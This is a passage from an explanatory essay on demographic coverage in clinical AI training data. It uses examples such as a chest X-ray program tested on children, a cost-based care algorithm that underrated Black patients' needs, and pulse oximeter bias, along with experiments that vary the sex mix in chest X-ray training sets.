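# Representativeness of Training Data for Clinical AI: When Partial Demographic Coverage Is Acceptable and How to Disclose It

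## What it means for clinical data to represent patients

Clinical AI models learn from the records and images of past patients, then read scans, estimate risks or suggest diagnoses for new patients, who often differ from the past ones. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that marks signs of disease on chest X-rays, was trained on 262,445 X-rays, all of adults, and is cleared in Europe for patients aged 14 and over. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran it on the X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a university hospital in Freiburg, Germany. It flagged 175 of the 200 children who had a relevant finding, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. It also flagged 134 of the 758 who had none. Among children without a finding, it flagged about 26% of those aged 2 to 6 and about 10% of those aged 7 to 14. Agarwal and colleagues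 suspect the cause is the thymus, a gland that is large in small children and casts a shadow resembling an enlarged heart. One of the authors works for Lunit, though the paper states that the company had no part in the design or the analysis.

One can read this result as showing that the data left out children, which would cause false alarms in small children. One can also read it as showing that the maker knew whom the data left out and set an age limit, so the errors affected patients for whom it had never offered the program in Europe. Must the data behind any clinical model cover everyone, or is it enough to know whom they miss? The second answer leads to selective deployment, which means using a model only for the groups in which there is reason to expect it to work and giving everyone else ordinary care. Either answer depends on what it means for data to "cover" or "represent" a patient,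 and people use both words loosely.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They use training data to set the model's internal numbers. The program produces an answer for an X-ray, and an algorithm compares it with the radiologist's answer and adjusts the numbers to shrink the difference. Developers use validation data to choose among versions of the model and to decide when to stop training. They hold back test data until the end, then use them to estimate how well the finished model works on new patients. "External validation" means testing a model on patients from places or periods that did not supply its training data, so despite the name it belongs with the test data. The Freiburg study was an external validation.

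A group can be missing from the training data, the test data or both, and the consequences differ. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) therefore distinguishes representation bias, a fault in sampling the development data, from evaluation bias, a fault at the testing stage.

A gap in the training data may cause errors. *Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, 2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can expect health AI to work well for groups that the training data grossly under-represent. This seems right as a starting assumption, but it is a poor substitute for a test. Lunit's training data included no children, yet the program flagged 88% of the children aged 2 to 6 who had a finding, about the same share as among older children. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a toy experiment that shows why the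 effects of gaps differ so much. Several models learned to tell whether a point lay inside or outside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters removed the training points around one ear, the models missed 54% of the cat's points there, compared with under 5% overall. When they removed a patch far from the outline, performance in that patch differed from the overall figure by only about 4%.

A gap in the test data hides errors rather than causing them. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained models on four collections of adult chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart, then ran them on X-rays of healthy people, so every alarm was false. False alarms showed no consistent trend with age among adults, but among children under 11, from a hospital in Vietnam, they became more frequent the younger the child, whichever adult collection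 the models were trained on. A young child's heart normally takes up more of the chest than an adult's. Testing only on adults would not have revealed the problem.

Gaps in test data can also hide good performance in an under-represented group. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* points out that researchers first analysed one leading model on a cohort of US veterans, 94% of them men, and so could say little about women. The same paper reports that two other models transferred between men and women in both directions without trouble once the analysis allowed for different rates of kidney injury.

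Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test gap exists. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 192 datasets used in published tests of commercial eye-imaging software. The studies reported age for 52% of the datasets, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%. These omissions are failures of dataset documentation, the written account of where data came from and whom they leave out.

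### Measures of performance

The Freiburg counts are enough to define the two most common measures.

| | Program flags a finding | Program flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 175 | 25 | 200 |
| No finding | 134 | 624 | 758 |
| Total | 309 | 649 | 958 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 175 of 200, or 87.5%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag, here 624 of 758, or 82.3%. Both depend on the cut-off for a positive result. The program scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and Lunit recommends treating scores of 15 or more as positive, which suits adults. When Agarwal and colleagues raised the cut-off to 44.5, which suited these children better, specificity rose to 92.4% and sensitivity fell to 80.0%.

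AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The program's AUROC was 0.94 overall, 0.91 in the younger children and 0.96 in the older ones.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model assigns 100 patients a 20% risk of a disease, about 20 of them should have it. If only 10 do, the model overstates the risk. AUROC does not detect this error because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, and doubling every patient's predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, warns that a model with an AUROC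 of 0.95 can still be dangerous, because surgeons may remove lymph nodes unnecessarily if the model overstates the risk that womb cancer has spread to them. Studies nonetheless report calibration less often than ranking, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024).

Any of these measures can look good for a whole cohort but be poor for a small group within it. In *Bias in medical AI*, Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) attribute this danger to overreliance on whole-cohort figures. Suppose a model is right for 90% of 9,900 patients and for 60% of another 100. Its overall accuracy is 89.7%, and the 0.3-point drop from 90% is easy to overlook. The 60% is visible only in subgroup performance, which is the same measure calculated separately for each group.

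### Three meanings of "representative"

In 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on the term "representative sampling" because people used it to mean many different things. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) applied their list of meanings to AI. They found that ten of the 108 papers introducing datasets at one section of a leading AI conference in 2021 asserted representativeness without justifying it. Three of the term's meanings matter most for clinical data.

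In the most familiar sense, a dataset is representative if each group appears in it at its true share of the target population. This seems to be what Amit Kaushal, a physician at Stanford, had in mind when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that "AI algorithms should mirror the community". In a second sense, the dataset needs at least one member of every relevant group, in any proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare this to Noah's Ark. A third sense requires enough members of each group. Shahbazi and colleagues treat a group as covered only when its count in the dataset exceeds a threshold, which depends on the application. They cite rules of thumb of about 30, or of 20 to 50. This is the most useful sense of coverage in medicine, where a dataset needs enough usable cases from a group to train a model for it or test a model on it.

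A dataset can be representative in one sense but not in another. If a minority makes up 1% of a country's population, a dataset of 10,000 patients that exactly matches the population's proportions will include 100 members of that minority. If 5% of them have the disease in question, there are five cases. If the developers then set aside a fifth of the data for testing, they can expect about 20 members of the minority in the test set, one of them with the disease. With one case, the measured sensitivity for this group will be either 0% or 100%, and neither is a meaningful estimate. The rules of thumb do not help much here, since 100 people is well above them even though too few have the disease.

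In smaller datasets, chance can determine whether a group is included at all. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou et al., 2025) examined 458 tasks from competitions in which teams build models on shared medical images. The median test set had 102 cases. A random sample of that size has roughly a one-in-three chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

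A dataset can also include enough patients from a minority without resembling the country. If developers recruited 2,000 members of the minority and 8,000 other patients, the same disease rate would give them 100 cases from the minority, enough for a serious test, but a plain average over the dataset would be misleading. Statisticians can correct for this by weighting the results, though weighting can't supply cases that nobody collected. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts that deliberately oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the results to match the make-up of the US population.

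Subgroups shrink quickly when attributes are combined. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of pregnant patients, who might make up 5% of a dataset of adults aged 18 to 60 even under perfect sampling, and pregnant patients over 40, who would be rarer still.

### Representative of whom

Whether a dataset is representative depends on the target population. A dataset of adults may represent the patients of an adult clinic very well and not represent those of a children's hospital at all. For a clinical model, the natural target is the intended-use population, the patients for whom the maker says the model may be used. That population can change while the product keeps its name. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier release of Lunit's software at a Korean hospital, when the software was intended for patients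 aged 19 and over. The European clearance starts at age 14, so it covers 16-year-olds, whom the intended use at the time of that study excluded.

Their results also suggest that "children" is too broad a group. Across 2,273 X-rays of patients from birth to 18, sensitivity was 67.2% and specificity 91.1%. Shin and colleagues then excluded enlarged hearts, for which doctors apply different norms to small children, and found that patients aged 2 or under accounted for 81.5% of the remaining wrong results. Without those patients, sensitivity was 86.4% and specificity 97.9%. These figures may overstate the program's accuracy, because the single radiologist who set the reference answers could see its output. Still, the important age boundary seems to have been near the third birthday, far below the 19th birthday given on the label.

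Models may also be used on patients their makers did not intend. Erdman and colleagues note that only 17% of the medical AI devices authorised in the United States are labelled for children, and that doctors with no alternative may use adult devices on them. A coverage gap is therefore a group of intended or likely patients for whom the dataset has too few usable cases, or none.

Debate about such gaps often centres on race, which is poorly recorded. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 studies of clinical models, reports that 84% gave no ethnic breakdown of their patients. Other attributes matter as much. On age, Erdman and colleagues found 4,558 children among 489,743 patients in public imaging datasets, under 1%, although children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems. The shortage varies by type of imaging, with about six adult images for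 every child's image in ultrasound and 295 in MRI. On sex, Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, found a moderate or high imbalance in 53 of the 83 studies that reported it, about half of them skewed towards men. Skin tone matters when a model analyses photographs of skin, and Cross and colleagues report that most melanoma models were trained mainly on images of light-skinned patients.

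Language matters for models that answer questions in text. According to *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), the test questions for such models are mostly written as if the patient were a working-age adult in a rich, English-speaking region, and only 0.21% of them concern malaria. Disability also matters, because a chest X-ray looks different when the patient cannot stand for it.

### Where the data come from

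Researchers have counted location more often than any other patient attribute, partly because papers usually name their hospitals even when they include no other information about the patients. Location is also a proxy for other factors, such as diet, climate, exposure to chemicals and how local doctors practice.

*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) is the best-known American count, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It examined studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic models on US patients. Of the 56 studies with an identifiable location, 22 used patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York, and 34 states had no identifiable cohort. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) counted datasets by country worldwide, using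 papers from 2019. In a hand-checked sample of about 500 papers that stated their source, 40.8% of the datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China.

Newer counts find the data still concentrated, though not always in the same countries. Reinke and colleagues examined competitions held from 2018 to 2023 and found US data in 70% of tasks and African data in 1.0%. Chen and colleagues counted studies, up to January 2024, of models already in clinical use. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, the largest share came from China (28.7%), followed by the United States (18.9%), and none came from low-income countries. These percentages don't establish a trend, because one count is of datasets, another of competition tasks and another of studies. Location also doesn't establish who the patients were, since a hospital in California may treat a very mixed population.

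Clinical trials of AI are concentrated in much the same regions as the training data. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 81% of 8,532 registered studies are in Western Europe, North America and East Asia, with 2.2% in Africa and 1.0% in South Asia. Patients missing from the training data are therefore likely to be missing from many of the trials too.

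## How thin data on a group produces errors

A model can fail a group because it learned from too few of the group's cases. It can also fail because the disease looks different in that group, is rarer or more common there, or because hospitals measured or labelled the group's cases less well. Any of these can produce the same poor test result, but more data from the group fixes only some of them. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) warns that different causes can leave the same pattern in a dataset. Choosing the right fix takes someone who knows how the data was produced.

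### Too few cases to learn from

Because training reduces a model's average error over all the training cases, a group that supplies 1% of them has little influence on the result. Having few cases also makes it hard to tell real patterns from chance. If 12 of a group's 15 sick patients had a fever, fever may be typical of the disease in this group, or the high count may be luck. Developers deliberately limit how much models learn from patterns that rest on a handful of cases, because many such patterns disappear in new patients. According to Cross and colleagues, the model then falls back on the average trend. This makes its predictions for the small group uninformative, especially for the group's unusual patients.

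Collecting more cases from the group fixes this problem, which is probably what most people have in mind when they ask for representative data. A cheaper remedy is to give the existing cases more weight. If a group makes up 10% of patients but 1% of the data, developers can count each of its cases about ten times. This restores the balance but adds no information, and it also multiplies the influence of any unusual patient by ten. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) point out that such weighting is correct on average but gives unstable results when a group is severely under-represented. In their experiments, weighting helped the smallest groups most, though less than a better mix of data did.

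### Signs that mean something different

Jones and colleagues use the term "presentation disparity" for cases where the same disease produces different features in different groups. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere, the disease will look more advanced in that region's scans. Cross and colleagues note that melanoma looks different on dark skin. Differences in laboratory practice can have a similar effect. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model trained on American cancer slides that misdiagnoses Turkish patients, partly because laboratories in the two countries stain tissue differently.

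More data help here only if the model's inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to. Suppose a shadow on a scan means disease in 80% of patients in group A but 20% in group B, the shadow is equally common in both groups, and nothing else on the scan distinguishes them. If group B supplies 10% of the training cases, the model will learn a blended risk of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% and assign it to everyone with the shadow. If developers then collect enough cases to make group B half of the data, the blend becomes 50%, which is still 30 percentage points too high for group B and is now 30 points too low for group A. With an input that reveals the group, the model can learn 80% for A and 20% for B, and extra cases from B will make the second estimate more precise.

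Some medical images reveal a patient's group much more clearly than others. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained models to predict patients' groups from medical images alone, across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUROC for predicting sex was at least 0.98 from chest X-rays but only 0.64 from photographs of the retina, little better than guessing. A chest X-ray model can therefore learn separate patterns for men and women, while a retinal model may need the patient's sex as an extra input.

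Even then, accuracy may differ between the two groups. A disease can be harder to see in one of them, and Jones and colleagues caution that a difference in performance does not by itself prove that a model is faulty.

### One threshold for different disease rates

Suppose that in both group A and group B, a sign appears in 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't. The disease affects 20% of group A and 2% of group B.

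| Out of 1,000 people | Sick, with the sign | Healthy, with the sign | Share of those with the sign who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Group B | 18 | 98 | 16% |

A model that learned almost entirely from group A will assign a 69% risk to anyone with the sign. If doctors take a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 50%, they will biopsy 116 of every 1,000 people in group B, 98 of whom are healthy. The model has read every scan correctly, but its risk estimates are badly calibrated for group B.

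Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, separate this case from faulty labelling for that reason. The link between image features and disease may hold in every group, yet a single threshold will produce unequal results. Developers who know the disease rate in group B can correct the predicted risks with a simple calculation, without collecting new images or retraining the model. The kidney-injury models fit this description, since they transferred between men and women once the analysis allowed for different rates of injury.

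Even when the risk estimates are correct, the right threshold depends on the harms of missing a case and of treating a healthy person, which data on disease rates don't measure. After the correction, people in group B with the sign have a 16% risk, so none of them reaches the 50% threshold, and sensitivity in that group falls from 90% to zero. This may be the right outcome if a biopsy is dangerous and the disease is mild. It is plainly wrong if the disease is deadly and the biopsy is trivial, but in that case 50% was probably too high for group A too.

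Developers also need to know why the rates differ, as two examples from Jones and colleagues show. Alzheimer's disease really is more common in older people, so a model that reads brain scans should use age. But in a skin clinic's dataset, the rates may differ between racial groups only because some patients have trouble reaching the clinic. A model that learns those rates will be wrong wherever access is more equal. Targeted data collection can help here because the misleading rates came from missing patients.

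### Labels and measurements that are worse for one group

Labels are the answers a model learns from, and people or programs may produce them less accurately for some patients. Jones and Glocker give the example of developers who use a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If the language model is less accurate in one language, patients whose reports are in that language get worse labels.

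They also tested the effect of such faults by relabelling a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy in each of their eleven combinations. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on correct labels. Where images gave little indication of the group (an AUROC below 0.9), the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. Where images revealed the group clearly, accuracy fell, mostly in the mislabelled group. A model that can tell groups apart can learn each group's own pattern, but it can also learn the errors in that group's labels. More cases with the same faulty labels would only reinforce those errors.

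The inputs can be faulty too. Cross and colleagues describe a hypothetical algorithm that ranks emergency patients for beds by medical history. If a patient's heart failure is on file at a different hospital, the algorithm treats that patient like someone who never had it. Poorer patients more often receive care at several hospitals, so the algorithm will underestimate their risk more often. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that records of underserved patients are generally more likely to be incomplete or inaccurate, and that even perfect records would still reflect unequal treatment.

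If a model knows a patient's group, data can partly make up for an input that is less accurate for that group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines family history of disease, which the records under-report for Black participants. A model without race as an input treated a blank family history as equally reassuring for everyone and so underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race, calibration improved, and Black participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. Critics of race adjustment fear the opposite effect, that it will move Black patients into lower risk categories and reduce their access to screening. This result doesn't show that race adjustment is harmless elsewhere, and a complete family history would be better than a correction for a missing one.

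### How much more data can help

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how a group's error falls as data accumulate:

error in group g ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total number from all groups. A negative power means division, so when p = 0.5 the first term is σ² divided by the square root of n_g.

- **σ² · n_g^(−p)** is the error that only the group's own cases can reduce. The constant σ² sets its size, and the exponent p sets how quickly it shrinks.
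- **τ² · n^(−q)** is the error that anyone's cases can reduce, because some of what the model must learn is common to all patients. The constants τ² and q play the same parts as σ² and p.
- **δ** is the floor, the error that remains however many cases the developers collect.

In the paper, σ, τ and δ have a subscript g because each group has its own values. The exponents are the same for all groups in the theory, but Rolf and colleagues let them differ between groups when they fitted the formula to real data.

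The formula can be derived exactly for a simple case in which a blood marker rises with kidney damage at the same rate in two groups but starts from a different baseline in each. The model can learn the rate from everybody but a group's baseline only from that group, and the error from estimating the baseline shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g. With 10 cases from the group, uncertainty about the baseline adds about 10% to the unavoidable error, and with 100 cases it adds about 1%. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, σ is zero and the group's own cases have no special value. τ is zero when developers train a separate model for each group, since other groups' cases then don't help.

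To illustrate how the terms behave together, suppose hypothetical values of σ² = τ² = 1, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, with the whole dataset held at 10,000 cases, so that each extra case from the group replaces one from outside it.

| Cases from the group | Term for the group's own cases | Term for all cases | Floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.160 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
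| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.074 |

The first 900 extra cases reduce the group's error by 0.068, while the next 4,000 reduce it by less than 0.02. If the same constants apply to the other patients, their error rises by only about 0.0005 when the group grows from 100 cases to 1,000.

A group's error depends more on its number of cases than on its share of the dataset. A group with 1,000 cases in a dataset of 10,000 has an error of 0.092. If the dataset grows to 100,000 and the group still has 1,000 cases, its share drops from 10% to 1%, but its error falls slightly, to 0.085. A group that makes up 10% of a dataset of 1,000 has only 100 cases, and its error is 0.182. A developer who reports that a minority is present "in proportion" has therefore said little about how well the model will work for it.

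Oversampling small groups can improve average accuracy across the whole population. Rolf and colleagues prove that, if groups differ only in size, average error is lowest when the smallest groups make up a larger share of the training data than of the population. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data. Because of the diminishing returns shown in the table, an extra case reduces error more in a small group than in a large one.

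These numbers are not a guide to any real model. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, and only photographs of animals and vehicles gave values of p near 0.5. For photographs of skin lesions, the one medical dataset, p was 0.20 for patients aged 55 or over and 0.13 for younger ones. Halving the error in the first term takes four times as many cases from the group when p is 0.5, and 32 times as many when p is 0.20. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the fitted values literally, since quite different values can fit the same results, but the returns on skin images do seem to diminish much faster than in the table.

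The formula also applies only above a minimum group size, set at 200 for the skin images, so it gives no guidance for the smallest groups, which are often the ones in dispute. It also implies that adding data from other patients never does harm, which the paper's own experiments on skin images contradict.

Its most important limit is the floor. Suppose the group's labels are so poor that δ is 0.15 instead of 0.05. Even with full coverage at 5,000 cases, the error is 0.174, worse than the 0.160 for the same group with 100 well-labelled cases. Developers may not notice, because they measure error against the labels they have. If the test labels have the same fault as the training labels, the model will seem to perform well. Rolf and colleagues concede that choosing the best mix of data for such labels would not serve the real goal.

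### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-known example is an American algorithm used to choose patients for extra care. Health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses more appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

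The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, for example, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

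Obermeyer and colleagues compared the model's scores with patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately would underrate Black patients' illness. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, distance, mistrust and doctors' behaviour may have kept some Black patients from getting care. In a simulation, healthier White patients above the cut-off were replaced with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

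The dataset included thousands of Black patients, and adding more would not have helped, because a larger sample would only have let the algorithm predict their low costs more precisely. Changing the label did help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, each with a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal risk scores by 84%.

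The manufacturer's first choice, to predict cost, was defensible. The programmes exist partly to save money, other developers also predicted cost, and claims data record costs reliably. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, which makes the example more worrying. Doctors, who saw the patients' records and made most of the enrolment decisions, corrected only a small part of the bias.

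Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a method, AEquity, for judging in advance whether a gap calls for more patients or a new label. It trains a small network on growing samples from each group and estimates how many cases the network needs to learn what that group's data look like. If that number differs widely between groups under one label but is similar under another, Gulamali and colleagues recommend the second label. If the problem is the sampling, they recommend collecting more cases, either from all groups equally or from the disadvantaged one.

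A test of this method on the cost example used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Among high-risk patients chosen by total cost, the number of cases needed differed between Black and White patients by a factor of about 1.4. Among those chosen by chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. The method therefore favoured chronic conditions, which was already known to be the better label. It also favours labels that make the groups look alike, which could mislead where a disease takes different forms in them.

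### Oximeters that read too high

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through the skin, usually on a finger. Oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen, and in several studies they overestimate it more in people with darker skin. The danger is hidden hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter shows a safe level, such as 92% to 96%, while the true level, measured in a sample of arterial blood, is below 88%. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites two studies that found hidden hypoxaemia three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, another that found it twice as often, and one notable exception.

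*Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of oximeter and blood readings from 1,061 children. The oximeters read an average of 4.3 percentage points too high in Black children and 3.5 points too high in White children. Hidden hypoxaemia occurred in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of readings from White children. A difference of less than one point in average error can therefore matter a good deal near a threshold.

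*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one maker's devices, objects that nearly all the recent hospital studies pool readings from several makers' devices and so cannot show which oximeters are at fault. This is a fair criticism for judging a particular product, but it is less reassuring to someone training a model on hospital records, which may well contain the same mixture of devices.

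Whether a model can learn to correct the readings depends on the kind of error. If an oximeter reads one point too high in every member of a group, the error is like the different baseline in the blood-marker example. A model that knows the group, and has enough of its cases with blood samples, can learn to subtract one point. It can't subtract random scatter, which changes from one reading to the next. In the children's study the scatter was the same in both groups. But *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which covers US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019, found both a larger average error and worse precision in Black patients. Even when a Black patient's oximeter had recently agreed with a blood sample, a later normal reading was less reassuring than it would have been for a White patient. In the formula, the average error is in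 the part that the group's own cases can reduce, and the scatter is in δ. Race is also only a rough guide to skin colour, so a correction by race will be wrong for many individuals.

Oximeters can introduce errors into a model's labels as well as its inputs. Sleep clinics often use them to count the times a patient's breathing falters at night. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that investigators at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, compared this method with direct measurement of airflow. The oxygen-based method detected roughly 20% fewer of the events in Black participants than in White participants. A model trained with oxygen-based scores as labels would presumably underestimate sleep apnoea in Black patients, however many of them were in the training data.

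The direct remedy is a more accurate oximeter. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft recommendations for testing oximeters, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, partly because of concern about how skin pigmentation affects readings. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that the agency has cleared a sensor with a typical error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. New sensors will improve future records, but they can't correct the readings already in hospital archives, and developers will keep training models on those readings for years.

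### When a gap does no harm

A model can serve a group well without training data from it, but only if the disease appears in that group the same way as in the patients who supplied the data. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) expresses this condition in terms of P(X | Y), the probability of seeing an image X in a patient whose disease status is Y. If P(X | Y) is the same in both groups, then by Bayes' rule the risk attached to a given image can differ only because the disease rate, P(Y), differs, and developers can correct for that. The group's images must also fall within the range the model has seen. Outside that range the model has to extrapolate, so it gains little from the relation between image and disease being the same in both groups.

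The measurements must be equally good in both groups. If a group is wholly absent from the training data, this applies mainly to the inputs when the model is used, because the model learned nothing from that group's labels. The quality of those labels matters when somebody tests the model on the group. The outcome the model predicts must also mean the same thing for the new group, which was not true when the outcome was cost.

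Finally, the threshold must suit the group's disease rate, its measurements and the harms of each kind of error. The review of skin pigmentation cites a study in which an oximeter reading of 92% was a reliable target for adequate oxygen in White patients, but Black patients needed 95%. A hospital could apply the 95% target without any retraining, but finding that target required blood samples from Black patients.

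These conditions can hold for part of a group, as they did with the Freiburg children. Lunit's chest X-ray program had learned from adults, and what it learned largely carried over to children aged 7 to 14, but it probably misread a healthy thymus as disease in younger ones. Training the model on X-rays of small children might teach it to tell a thymus from a heart, which a new threshold can't do.

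## Experiments that change the mix of patients in the training data

Researchers can test whether more training cases from a group would improve a model's performance for that group by training the same kind of model on several mixes of patients and comparing the results in each group. Some experiments swap patients while keeping the total number of training cases fixed, so that each extra woman, for example, replaces a man. Others add patients, usually from another hospital's records. The two types of experiment have given rather different results.

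### Swapping men for women in chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to recognise 14 chest conditions using the NIH archive, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The male and female sets contained the same number of cases of each condition, so different disease rates could not explain the results. They ran the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

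Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. When a sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUROC was still significantly lower than with a balanced set, but it did not differ significantly between a balanced set and one made up entirely of that sex. Rolf and colleagues found a similar plateau when they varied the share of patients aged 55 or over in a fixed number of skin-lesion photographs. Error across all patients rose sharply only when the older group's share fell below about 20%.

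Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, describe the statistically significant losses in the 2020 experiment as not large. They ran a similar experiment for COVID-19, with 11 mixes of men and women and six training sets that each covered a single age range. Sex had a slight effect in two of their three diagnostic tasks, and the effect of age was more consistent but still small. However, all their COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the others from a separate archive. A model could therefore score well by recognising the source of an image, whatever the patient's age or sex, and this may have hidden a larger effect.

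The 2020 experiment also had a weakness, because some patients in the NIH archive have as many as 184 X-rays and so a few people can dominate the training. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the swap with one image per patient, on both the NIH archive and another called CheXpert. The share of women still affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain every gap. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models tested on the NIH archive did better on men even when they had trained only on women, while the pattern was reversed on CheXpert.

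One suspected cause of the gap between men and women was breast tissue, which can obscure the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They then trained pneumothorax models on each archive and tested them on the other. The gap was large only when the test images came from the NIH archive, regardless of which archive supplied the training images. The cause must lie at least partly in the NIH images or their labels, so changing the training mix would not remove the gap. They found signs of frequent label errors, especially in the NIH archive, but could not establish that these errors caused the gap.

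Equal numbers do not guarantee equal performance on skin images either. In *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020) trained a melanoma classifier on images of 886 men and 858 women. Its AUROC was 0.76 for men and 0.90 for women. The training set had more patients under 60 than older ones (1,087 against 657), yet the model did worse on the younger group (0.76 against 0.84). When the researchers discouraged the network from encoding sex during training, the gap between men and women shrank from 0.14 to 0.05, but only because AUROC fell to 0.73 for men and 0.78 for women. They did not vary the mix of patients, so adding images of men might still have improved performance for men.

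### Removing whole sources from a skin archive

The skin-lesion archive that Rolf and colleagues used combines images from several studies. They removed one study at a time from the training set, retrained the model and tested it on all the studies. Removing a study generally made the model worse on that study's images. Removing the largest study, SONIC, improved the model's performance on images from the other studies.

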